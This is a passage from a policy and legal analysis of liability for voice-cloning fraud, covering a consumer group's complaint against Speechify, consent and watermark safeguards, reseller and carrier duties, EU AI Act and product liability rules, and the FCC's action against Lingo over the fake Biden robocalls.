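The complaint describes two consent steps. Customers ticked a box declaring they had the right to the voice and typed in a name, which CFA says the company did not verify. Studio also asked the speaker to read a script aloud. CFA calls this step a false safeguard, alleging that it did not confirm what it appeared to. In 2025, Consumer Reports found only the declaration, so Speechify may have added the script since then.

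CFA alleges that Speechify had no working filter for fraudulent text. It cites the company's terms, which say that Speechify does not systematically review what users submit, and its privacy policy, under which employees generally do not look at those submissions. CFA infers from this that there was no moderation, but a footnote in the complaint describes a policy of acting on users' reports, which is a form of moderation. However, a fraudster's victim is unlikely to know which tool to report.

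CFA also objects to how Speechify marketed the product. The company's website said that customers could "clone anyone's voice in seconds", and its blog promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator" for uses such as pranks, though CFA found no sign that Obama had agreed to it.

The complaint uses these facts to support charges of unfairness and deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act and the equivalent state laws. The unfairness charge is that weak checks expose people who have never used Speechify to impersonation they cannot avoid, even though better checks are affordable. The deception charge is that a checkbox or script that looks like a safeguard misleads customers into thinking the company is preventing abuse.

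The unfairness charge fits better than the deception charge. A grandmother who sends bail money never saw the tick box, so it could not have misled her. A company could also escape the deception charge by removing the box and offering no safeguard.

CFA also cites three newer state laws. Pennsylvania's digital forgery statute penalises creating and distributing a realistic imitation of someone without consent, and CFA's best example is the Obama simulator, a voice that Speechify itself supplied. Washington's law, as CFA describes it, covers people who knowingly distribute a forged likeness with intent to defraud or harass, or for another unlawful purpose. The tests show that Speechify's tool would read out a scam, but that is weak evidence that the company intended one. Tennessee's ELVIS Act has its own rule for makers of tools. CFA also argues that Section 230, the federal law protecting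 online services from liability for other people's content, does not cover speech that a company's own model generates.

The complaint's largest gap is that it does not trace any real scam to Speechify. A similar gap hurt the case against Rytr, but CFA has a better answer because impersonation by phone is a well-documented crime. An agency that can demand company records could also look for victims, which a group of law students could not do.

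The Consumer Federation of America (CFA, 2026) said that companies cannot release powerful tools without meaningful safeguards "and then claim no responsibility". Speechify does not appear to have replied in public, and CFA says that the company did not answer Consumer Reports' questions in 2025 either. Neither the FTC nor any attorney general appears to have announced an investigation.

### What the companies have changed

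Speechify has since tightened its consent requirement for software developers who build its voices into their own products through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. These developers used to meet the requirement by sending the speaker's name and email address. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the company ended that option on 23 September 2026. The speaker must now read out a phrase that Speechify issues for the occasion, and Speechify checks the words. Speechify's *API* notice explains that the software also compares the speaker with the voice in the sample, so an account holder can't consent on someone else's behalf. According to Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*, the company keeps the recording as proof.

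Speechify normally gives customers 12 months' notice of such changes. It said it gave less this time because unverified cloning is "a safety liability, not just an old shape".

That sentence would help CFA, but it does not settle the complaint. The new rule covers the API, whereas CFA tested the products that Speechify sells directly to the public, and voices cloned before the change still work. Speechify has not said that the complaint prompted the change. Still, the change makes it hard to argue that a real consent check is impractical, because Speechify has built one and requires its business customers to use it. Speechify says it now also refuses API cloning requests from places where the feature is unavailable, and its *Platform release notes* say that cloned voices on one newer model need manual approval.

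ElevenLabs lists more protections. *An update on our preparation for elections* says that everyone who uses the company's cloning tools must give contact and payment details, which the company uses to block accounts linked to fraud. Its *Safety* page adds that staff and software monitor for abuse and that the company refers illegal activity to the police.

ElevenLabs applies its strictest consent check to Professional Voice Cloning, which copies a voice more faithfully than its simpler Instant Voice Cloning. Fora Soft (2026), a software company, lists the professional version from $22 a month and the instant version from $6. ElevenLabs' safety page mentions technological verification only for the professional version, so the weakness that Consumer Reports found may remain in the instant version. The instant version is good enough for a scammer imitating a grandson on a bad phone line.

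### How the safeguards work and what they miss

A consent recording tests whether the owner of a voice has agreed to the clone. Microsoft's *Add user consent to the personal voice project* has speakers state their own name and the company that will use the synthetic voice. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from the AI model host Hugging Face, recommends a live recording of a sentence the speaker has not said before, which ties the agreement to one clone. Software can then compare the recording with the sentence and the voice sample. Hugging Face concedes that the consent recording could be synthetic. The method can also fail to detect that a speaker agreed under pressure or did not understand what the clone was for.

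Supporters of such a check seldom mention that a strict rule would exclude some people who have lost the ability to speak through accident or illness. These people have perhaps the best reason to want a clone, and ElevenLabs promotes its technology as a way to restore their voices. Some of them have old recordings but can no longer read a phrase aloud, so a developer would need another route for them, such as staff review of the request. Consumer Reports has suggested that companies supervise cloning more generally, instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself service.

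Voice-cloning software can block particular voices without requiring anything of the speaker, by comparing each new clone with a list and refusing matches. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes its list as covering prominent public figures, and the company says it blocks hundreds of politicians and celebrities. A working block on Biden's voice would have stopped Carpenter from cloning it. Such a list doesn't protect the grandson whose voice is cloned for a bail scam, because he isn't on it, and extending it to everyone would require a voice sample from every person.

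Identity checks are meant to deter criminals and help investigators find them. Consumer Reports wants companies to collect customers' names, email addresses and credit card details so that investigators can trace a fraudulent recording to a customer. The company must also keep records connecting each recording to the account that made it, which ElevenLabs said on an older safety page that its systems do. Together, the checks and records would have led an investigator to Carpenter, and only through him to Kramer. Tracing also happens after the event, and a false identity or stolen card can prevent it.

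An investigator first has to know which company to ask. Developers can help by adding a watermark, a pattern hidden in the audio that matching software can find later. ElevenLabs also supports C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a file came from, and offers a public classifier that estimates whether its own tools made a clip. The security firm Pindrop identified the software behind the Biden calls without the developer's help and published its finding four days after the calls went out.

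These methods are less useful to someone answering a phone call. When a recording is played into a call, the information attached to the file is not transmitted. A watermark works only if it survives when the call compresses the sound and the listener has software to detect it. Brookman expects criminals to remove hidden markers or switch to tools that don't add them, but he still favours marking because it will deter some people from breaking the law and the technology may improve. California passed a law in 2024 requiring AI companies to provide detection tools and hidden identifiers.

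Finally, a developer can screen the scripts that users submit. Consumer Reports recommends software that flags and blocks phrases common in scams, which could easily catch the scripts in CFA's tests. It would struggle with Kramer's script, which gave voters bad advice in someone else's voice but didn't ask for money or bank details. A filter strict enough to catch more ambiguous messages would also obstruct novelists, and banks recording fraud warnings for customers.

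The consent recording is the most valuable of these measures for a private person whose relatives might get a scam call in a cloned voice. It does not depend on the speaker being famous or the script sounding suspicious, and it takes effect before the call is made.

### Lawsuits by the owners of the voices

Voice actors have tested some of these questions in court, but in cases where the developer allegedly cloned the voices itself. The best known is a class action against Lovo, brought by the law firm Pollock Cohen, which mentions it in *Voice Cloning Apps Make It Easy for Criminals to Steal Your Voice* (2025). Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say that anonymous buyers on the freelance site Fiverr paid them to record scripts for limited, private purposes, and that they later found Lovo selling clones of their voices under other names.

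In July 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed several of the plaintiffs' claims to proceed in *Lehrman v. Lovo*. These were for breach of contract, unauthorised commercial use of their voices under the state's civil rights law, deceptive practices under its consumer law, and copyright infringement over the use of Sage's original recordings. The judge dismissed their federal trademark claims and the rest of their copyright claims, including one about training the model. Copyright in a recording does not stop someone making a new recording that sounds like the same person.

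In *Vacker v. ElevenLabs*, two audiobook narrators, joined by authors and a publisher, alleged that ElevenLabs had used their audiobooks to create two of its stock voices. The parties settled without a decision on the merits. Google and Meta now face similar suits, and in August 2026 they were asking federal judges to dismiss claims by book narrators and others over the use of their voices (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026).

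The Lovo ruling helps people whose voice a company has copied and sold. It offers little to scam victims, who have usually lost money to a clone of someone else's voice made by a developer's customer. Lovo's own buyers also allegedly dealt with the actors, which gave the actors a contract to sue on, whereas a grandson whose voice is cloned for a bail scam has no such contract.

### Laws aimed at the tools

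Tennessee went further in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, which protects the voice of every individual, famous or not. The Act makes people liable if they publish a voice or make it available knowing that its owner has not authorised the use. It also makes people liable if they distribute a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation.

Speechify Studio would probably pass the second test, because a business can use it to clone its own narrator's voice. The Obama simulator is a more natural target, since its only function was to produce one man's voice, apparently without his consent. CFA relies mainly on the rule against publishing a voice. It argues that Speechify knows, "or at minimum should know", that customers are making unauthorised clones. But "should know" is a weaker standard than the knowledge CFA says the Act requires.

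Congress is considering a national version, the NO FAKES bill, which a bipartisan group reintroduced in April 2025. It would give people a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance and require platforms to remove unauthorised ones when notified. A toolmaker would be liable if its product was "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. Brookman supports the bill's aims but objects that it would exempt toolmakers in all but the narrowest circumstances and override many state laws.

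In November 2026, Fora Soft still described the American legislation as advancing in Congress. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Both measures base liability on a tool's main purpose, much as the Supreme Court did with Sony's video recorders. That protects general-purpose products, but it also means that a company with an honest purpose can operate without any consent check and not be liable under these tests. For someone who wants developers to install better safeguards, the Qchex approach is more useful because it bases liability on the precautions the company took.

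### Negligence and strict liability

A victim might also sue a developer under ordinary tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm. To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this caused the loss. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care.

Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove what a reasonable consent check looks like in an industry whose systems they cannot inspect. The developer would treat fraud losses as a cost of doing business, so it would have a reason to look for new safeguards even after meeting the accepted standard. Some legal scholars favour strict liability for certain AI harms, but at least one of them, Renee Henson, defends it for catastrophes, which are far more severe than a $5,000 bail scam.

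Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, makes a qualified case for negligence instead in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He is writing about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. One reason he gives is that negligence takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to people other than the company. A patient who gets her voice back, for example, may value it far above the subscription price. If the developer must pay for every fraud but can collect only the subscription, it may withdraw a product that does more good than harm. Under negligence, it can keep selling the product if it takes reasonable precautions.

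This argument is strongest for models with thousands of uses. A voice cloner has fewer, so its developer can predict more of the harm and may capture more of the benefit in its prices. But the accessibility uses suggest that the developer still isn't paid for some of the benefit.

Negligence law usually requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it comes about, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* when discussing autonomous AI agents. Developers object that they cannot foresee what each customer will do, but the law does not usually require them to. ElevenLabs could hardly have guessed Kramer's plan for New Hampshire, but voice-cloning companies plainly foresee impersonation, because they forbid it. Speechify's terms, for example, prohibit deceptive clones made without the speaker's explicit consent.

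The customer's crime does not automatically excuse the developer. Courts can hold a defendant negligent for failing to guard against a crime when the risk of that crime was the reason to take care. But the victim would still have to show that a particular failure by the developer caused the loss. An identity check might not have stopped Carpenter, who says he thought the job was legitimate, but requiring a recording of Biden's consent would have. A developer could also argue that a determined fraudster would have gone to a competitor or run an open-weight model.

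A more basic obstacle is that most victims of cloned voices lose money without suffering a physical injury, and American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses between strangers. Ramakrishnan proposes a wider duty of care where a model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a human wrongdoer would. He would also let some plaintiffs reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behavior is closely analogous to a crime or clearly less safe than people are entitled to expect. Neither proposal fits voice fraud neatly, because the cloning tool did what its customer asked and the wrongdoer was a person.

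California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, will not resolve these problems. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. The case follows alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's own agents and models. The state's allegations concern the developer's own conduct, whereas a voice-cloning victim would be trying to hold a developer responsible for a customer's conduct. A ruling on what counts as an adequate safeguard could still influence later cases, and the claim that OpenAI misled people resembles CFA's deception charge against Speechify.

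Ramakrishnan doubts that lawsuits alone would make developers careful, because the threat of liability can discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks. A voice-cloning company that searched its records for scams would create evidence that it knew about them, whereas it could claim ignorance if it never looked. He concludes that frontier AI needs regulation before harm occurs, with a government body or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks. For voice cloning, a rule requiring a consent recording would remove much of the incentive not to look, because the company would have to obtain the recording whatever it knew about its customers.

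## The case for duties on resellers and businesses that build on a model

A rule requiring a consent recording is easiest to apply when the developer deals directly with the person cloning the voice. But many people use a voice model through another company's product, so lawmakers must decide which company should obtain the recording.

A business that builds on a model usually connects to the developer through an API. Suppose a business sells an app for narrating audiobooks. It opens an account with the developer and receives a secret key, which its software attaches to every request. When a subscriber submits a script, the app forwards it to the developer's servers, gets the audio back and plays it under the app's own brand. The subscriber may never find out whose model produced the voice.

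### What the developer can see

The developer can inspect every script and voice sample, because its servers process them. But requests from all the app's subscribers arrive under one key, so ten thousand people can look like a single customer. The developer knows the business's name and payment details, while the business holds the subscribers' email addresses, card details and login records. If the developer notices a bail scam, it can refuse that script, but it cannot easily tell what else the same person has sent. If it disables the key, every honest subscriber loses the service too.

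A developer can narrow this gap by asking resellers to send a code for each user. OpenAI's API documentation recommends attaching a "safety identifier" to requests, such as a scrambled version of a username. OpenAI can then connect a series of bad requests to one person without learning who it is. The method relies on the reseller to assign the codes honestly, and a user who opens a second account may get a second code.

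Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users know their own plans but may not know the model's faults. They oppose putting the full burden on any one party, since that party would be liable for things outside its knowledge and control. They would instead take account of what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

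Reed and colleagues write mainly about regulated firms, such as banks, whose AI agents do something unexpected. In misuse, the AI can do just what the user asked, as when a fraudster clones a voice. For misuse, then, it matters more that the developer doesn't know who the user is or what he is doing.

### What the reseller can do

The reseller can fill much of that gap. It knows what its product is for, so it can spot suspicious behaviour that the developer would probably miss. A subscriber who clones 40 voices in a day is unusual in an audiobook app but might be normal in a dubbing studio. A firm that sells appointment reminders to dentists can also limit its customers to a few approved scripts, which no developer could do for all its customers.

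Resellers also choose many of the safeguards that users encounter. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies that deal with the public often add their own instructions and safety settings to a model, and that they strongly influence how people understand and use it. An app advertised for prank calls will attract different customers from one that sells narration, even if both run on the same model.

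Finally, a reseller can suspend one subscriber without suspending the others. It can also give investigators that subscriber's payment records, much as Life gave the FCC Kramer's name. Because the reseller earns money from each subscriber, supporters of these duties think it is fair to ask it to spend some of that money on checks.

### Small firms with little information

The main objection to these duties is that many resellers are small and know little about the model they sell. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that small British companies serving the public may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. He wants regulators to require suppliers to pass critical information down the chain, and to make sure firms further down can report problems to whoever can fix them.

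An audiobook app's limited knowledge of how the model works is a good reason not to hold it responsible for the model's training or for a watermark it cannot inspect. It is a much weaker reason to excuse the app from asking for a consent recording or closing a fraudster's account, because the app can do both without that knowledge.

Regulators would also have many firms to supervise. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations involved in AI. The total includes chipmakers, investors and universities, so it is not a count of resellers, and the search probably missed many small apps. But the search started from just 36 large model providers, which a regulator could inspect far more easily than all their customers.

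Competition is a further difficulty, because an honest app that asks for a consent recording may lose subscribers to one that does not. A small reseller may also be unable to pay damages, or may close and reopen under another name. A duty to take precautions applies even if the firm can't afford to compensate victims, but someone still has to check that it complies.

### Checking who buys access

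Developers can do some of that checking before they sell access. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves before using some of its more advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation must present a government-issued identity document. This makes it harder for a banned business to return under a new name, but it does not identify the people who use a verified business's app.

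In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud-computing companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. The proposal covers rented computing power, not access to a finished voice model, but the same approach could extend identity checks past the first buyer by making suppliers responsible for whether their resellers carry them out.

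These duties would not stop people who sell access without permission. In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of selling unauthorised access to its AI services, along with tools for getting round the safeguards, which customers used to make sexual images of celebrities and others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A legal duty to keep a consent check would do little to deter sellers like these, because they are in the business of getting round safeguards. The case also depended on a large company having the money and motive to investigate, whereas the people in the images would have struggled to work out whom to sue.

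### When a reseller removes the consent check

The harder case involves a legitimate reseller that skips a required safeguard. Suppose a developer sells a voice API on condition that its customers obtain a consent recording for every clone. A reseller builds a narration app but doesn't ask for the recordings because the extra step puts off new subscribers. One subscriber then clones a man's voice from an online video and uses it to phone the man's grandmother, who sends $5,000 for bail. The subscriber is liable for the fraud whatever rules apply to the companies. The open question is whether the developer or the reseller is liable too.

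The developer can prevent this by running the check itself, as Speechify now does for its API customers. If a reseller leaves that step out of its app, it should not get a new clone. The example therefore applies only to a developer that relies on its contract instead of running the check.

The contract lets the developer close the reseller's account and, if it includes an indemnity, make the reseller cover any damages the developer has to pay to others. The grandmother is not a party to the contract, and such agreements often state that outsiders cannot enforce them, so she gets nothing from either company this way. The indemnity may never apply, because it takes effect only if someone first makes the developer pay.

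The developer also has little reason to enforce a term against a customer who pays on time. Lingo had a similar promise from Life, and the calls went out anyway. In an example Brown gives from outside AI, Brazilian police found in 2021 that companies had been taking illegal gold from Indigenous land since 2015. Some of it may have ended up in phones and tablets, even though the technology industry had supplier codes of conduct and audits. Apple replied that it had removed more than 150 smelters and refineries from its supply chain since 2009.

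A voice developer can check its resellers more easily than Apple can check mines. An employee can subscribe to a reseller's app and try to clone a colleague's voice, as Consumer Reports did. But an ordinary contract doesn't oblige the developer to run such tests or act on the results, so some lawmakers want to make enforcement compulsory. California already requires developers to act against licensees that disable hidden identifiers.

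### The law on component suppliers

The grandmother might do better under product liability, the branch of tort law that deals with unsafe products. According to Lawfare, product liability in the United States covers distributors and retailers as well as manufacturers, so a company cannot escape liability simply because another firm made what it sold.

The law is more lenient towards companies that supply parts. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, makes a component supplier liable in two situations, which the blog AI Laws discusses. The first is when the component is defective and causes the harm. The second is when the component is sound, but the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A company that sells a good valve is not usually liable when a customer fits it to a badly designed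 boiler, but it may be if its engineers helped to design the boiler.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, applies this body of law to AI. It divides the making of an AI system into programming, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and implementation, each of which a different company may handle. It proposes that courts consider each company's expertise, the context of use, whether a supplier should have foreseen the specific use and risk, how far each company contributed to the harm, and at which stage a safeguard would have been most efficient.

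In the voice case, most of these factors count against the reseller. It knew the context, removed the safeguard, and could have foreseen the impersonation that the safeguard was meant to prevent. But the developer could have foreseen it too, has more expertise, and could have covered every reseller at once with a check on its own servers. A court could decide that leaving the check to customers made the component itself defective. If the developer's engineers had helped to build the app knowing that it had no check, the second part of the Restatement test would also matter.

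A mother sued Character.AI over the death of her teenage son, who had used its chatbot app, and also sued Google as a supplier of components. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and let the claim against Google proceed based on the allegation that Google had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether Google had done so.

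Unlike the boy's mother, the grandmother suffered a purely financial loss, which American product liability and negligence law generally do not cover. The component rules suggest that the reseller should be held responsible first, and perhaps the developer too, but she would probably recover nothing from either. A regulator could have more success. The Qchex case, in which the FTC acted against a website for failing to verify who controlled a bank account, would be a close precedent for acting against a reseller that had dropped a consent check.

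### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bases a company's preventive duties on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" differently, to mean a business between the developer and the user. Under the Act, a reseller that builds its own branded app on someone else's model is usually the provider of that app.

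The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants. Under Article 25, a reseller or other downstream company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on the duties that go with it, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although the companies may agree to divide the duties differently
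- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that the original provider must, where relevant, hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. A company that breaks these rules can be fined. This partly answers the complaint that small resellers depend on information they cannot get.

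However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore remove this duty, even if some customers ignore the sentence.

The July amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

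Ordinary voice cloning is not on the high-risk list, so the reseller in the example does not trigger Article 25 by removing the consent check. It might if it sold the tool for a listed purpose, such as influencing how people vote. A firm that turned a general voice model into a robocall service for swaying voters could therefore become a high-risk provider.

As a provider of a system that generates synthetic audio, the reseller must make its output detectable as artificial. This rule has applied to new systems since August 2026, and providers of older ones had until 2 December 2026 to comply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian telecoms regulator AKOS, stresses that the separate duty on people who use AI to make deepfakes was not postponed. A fraudster will ignore that duty, and the grandmother has no software on her phone to detect a mark. Neither rule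 requires the speaker's consent, so nobody is responsible under the AI Act for removing the consent check.

European lawmakers have adopted a stricter approach to sexual material. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not market a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards against this. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The ban on users covers only those who set out to make such material. If the subscriber had used the cloned voice for a sexually explicit recording, the reseller could have been in breach of the Act because of its missing safeguard. Nothing in this approach is specific to sexual material, so lawmakers could write a similar rule for voice cloning and fraud.

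### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act's fines do not compensate victims, but the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, lets them claim compensation. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that by 4 December the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament.

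The directive imposes strict liability, but a victim still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. It treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, but excludes the content of media files. The voice-cloning app is therefore a product under the directive, unlike the fake recording.

MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* points out that liability depends on a company's place in the supply chain. A reseller that puts its own brand on an app is liable as a manufacturer, even if it built no part of the model. A reseller that only sells another firm's product is a distributor. It is liable only if no manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

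A developer whose model goes into the app is liable if the model was defective and made the app defective. It has a defence if it can prove the fault lay in the app's design or in the reseller's instructions. In the voice case, the developer would argue that its API was safe with a consent check and that the reseller chose to leave the check out. If a court rejected this and held both liable, the victim could claim the full amount from either, which would help if the reseller had no money. The directive's concession for small software firms mainly helps those that supply components, because a manufacturer can waive its right to recover damages from them. A small reseller building on a large developer's model gets no similar protection.

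The grandmother would still not get her $5,000 back, because the directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise describes companies that sell AI agents under their own brand as liable for injuries but not for lost money.

If the fraud left her with a medically recognised psychological illness, she could claim for treatment and lost income. She would have to show that the app lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. But the directive's examples of foreseeable misuse are a machine operator losing concentration and children behaving in predictable ways. One passage refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which a reseller would quote to argue that foreseeable misuse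 does not include a fraudster's crime.

European victims who want to recover lost money must rely on each country's ordinary law, which often requires them to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but later withdrew it. Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, recommends something similar in research that Mozilla commissioned. Under her proposal, companies along the chain would share responsibility where a victim could show fault, and courts would ease or reverse the burden of proof and give victims better access to evidence. In the voice case, the grandmother could then ask the reseller why it removed the check and the developer why it allowed that.

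European politicians are discussing the idea again. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new rules. But the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about bringing back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member told the debate's sceptics, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works well for a faulty product that injures its owner, but is less apt for voice fraud, where the product works as its user intended and the victim never bought it.

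## The case for duties on telephone carriers

The main argument for putting duties on carriers is that a fraudster needs a telephone carrier to reach his victim's phone, whatever voice-cloning software he uses. If he runs into a consent check, he can try another tool or use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. A grandmother who sends bail money may never find out whose tool imitated her grandson, but the call reached her through a chain of carriers, and each carrier knew which customer or company had handed it the call.

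Supporters also point out that carriers can act on this knowledge. The caller is a paying customer of the first carrier, so that carrier can check who he is and refuse to connect his calls. Carriers further along can stop taking calls from a company that keeps sending them fraudulent ones. None of them has to listen to a call or judge whether a voice is real.

The argument does not cover scammers who avoid the telephone network by calling through WhatsApp or a similar app. But American carriers have had detailed duties to prevent illegal calls since 2021, so there is far more evidence about how such duties work for carriers than for AI developers or resellers.

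### How a carrier signs a call

Internet calling lets the caller's own equipment choose the number that appears on the recipient's screen, which makes it easy to show a false one. STIR/SHAKEN is the US system by which carriers digitally sign calls to vouch for that number. After Congress passed a law on robocalls in 2019, the FCC required most carriers to adopt the system by the end of June 2021. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from May 2026, describes how it works:

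1. A carrier registers. It needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, a company number and an entry in an FCC database. It then receives a credential, which it presents to one of 11 approved authorities to get a digital certificate. The certificate shows other carriers that the company is who it claims to be.
2. When a customer places a call, the carrier that puts the call onto the network decides how far it can vouch for the number. It records the number, its own name and a grade, known as an attestation, in a signed token that travels with the call.
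3. Any carriers in the middle pass the token along.
4. The carrier that serves the recipient uses the signer's public key, a code that anyone may look up, to check that the signature is genuine. It can then take the grade into account when it decides whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

A carrier may give a call an A, the top grade, only if it put the call onto the network itself, can identify the customer through a direct relationship, and has verified the customer's right to use the number. If it knows the customer but has not verified their right to use the number, it should give a B. A C usually means the carrier has no relationship with the caller, as is normal for calls it brings in from abroad.

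These grades don't measure whether the voice is genuine. A fraudster who opens an account, rents a number and plays a cloned voice over the phone can properly receive an A, because he has the right to use that number. A grandson who really is calling from abroad may get a C. The system's only protections against voice cloning are that it makes the grandson's own number harder to fake and records which carrier let the call in.

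Calls often lose their signatures on the way, because older equipment that doesn't use internet technology can't carry them. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, told the FCC that the share of calls reaching US phones with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. It blames the fall partly on routing over older networks. Several groups, including the debt collectors' trade association ACA International, say that scammers choose those routes on purpose.

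### Vetting customers and tracing calls

A signature is only as reliable as the checks behind it, so the FCC also has rules on whom carriers may serve. Under its know your customer (KYC) rule, a carrier that originates calls must take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop customers from using its network for illegal calls, which includes knowing who those customers are. Under the know your upstream provider (KYUP) rule, every carrier must take reasonable and effective steps to ensure that the companies that send it calls directly are not using it to carry "a high volume of illegal traffic". The FCC has so far let carriers choose how to vet these companies.

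Carriers must also register in the Robocall Mitigation Database and describe there what they do to prevent illegal calls. A carrier may accept calls directly from another company only if that company has an entry, so the FCC can shut a company out of the US network by removing its entry. The database had more than 11,000 entries in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Companies claimed full or partial use of STIR/SHAKEN in 6,689 of these entries, but only 2,143 companies were on the official list of those authorised to sign calls. The FCC asked whether some companies were sharing credentials.

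Investigators rely on traceback to find the source of an illegal call that gets through. The Industry Traceback Group, which traced the New Hampshire calls to Lingo, starts with the carrier that delivered the call and works back. Each carrier has 24 hours to say which company sent it the call. A signature can shorten the search because it identifies the carrier that signed. ZipDX, a telecoms company that monitors illegal robocalls, found that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks.

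### How Lingo came to vouch for a false number

Lingo gave all 3,978 of the fake Biden calls in its records an A-level attestation, which certifies that the carrier knows its customer and that the customer may use the number shown on caller ID. Lingo knew its customer, Life Corporation, but relied only on Life's assurance that the caller could use Kathy Sullivan's number.

The FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), which proposed fining Lingo, faults the company for relying on a one-page form from July 2021. Life used the form, which Lingo had written, to certify that it would identify its own customers and had a verified association with the numbers on its calls. Based on that form, Lingo gave every call from Life an A-level attestation, even when the number came from another company. Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed the calls that way. Five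 weeks later, it argued that the form was sufficient verification.

In its settlement with the FCC, Lingo cited its long experience with Life's traffic and its past research on Life. This evidence might have justified trusting Life to pay its bills, but it could not show who owned a telephone number in New Hampshire.

Lingo's defence had some support in the technical standard, which lists a business agreement among the ways to establish that a customer may use a number. The FCC replied in its notice that a generic form cannot satisfy the standard if it shifts the whole responsibility to the customer. The FCC's reading of "verified" is the more natural one, because a promise about every number a customer might ever use does not verify any one of them. But the FCC did not tell other carriers what would be enough, as a commissioner complained in a separate statement published by the FCC (2024).

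The right grade was probably a B. An industry technical report says that a call should normally get a B when the signing carrier did not supply the number. But a B does not oblige anyone to block a call, so giving one might have spared few voters. The FCC's other claim, that proper vetting would probably have exposed the hoax, is more persuasive, because somebody only had to call Sullivan and ask whether she had agreed to the use of her number.

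The FCC proposed to fine Lingo $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls that FCC staff had verified. In their lawsuit, the voters cited a higher figure of 13,235 calls, which Lingo also disclosed, but too late for the FCC to check.

### What the settlement required

Lingo's compliance plan replaced the form with checks against independent records. The law firm Mintz (2024) explains that Lingo must confirm the identity and line of business of each customer, and of each company that sends it calls. Lingo may give a call an A-level attestation only when it supplied the number itself. The FCC can extend the agreement by 12 months each time Lingo breaks the terms. TransNexus' *Lingo FCC compliance plan and lessons for other providers* warns other carriers that they can get into serious trouble over a caller they may not know.

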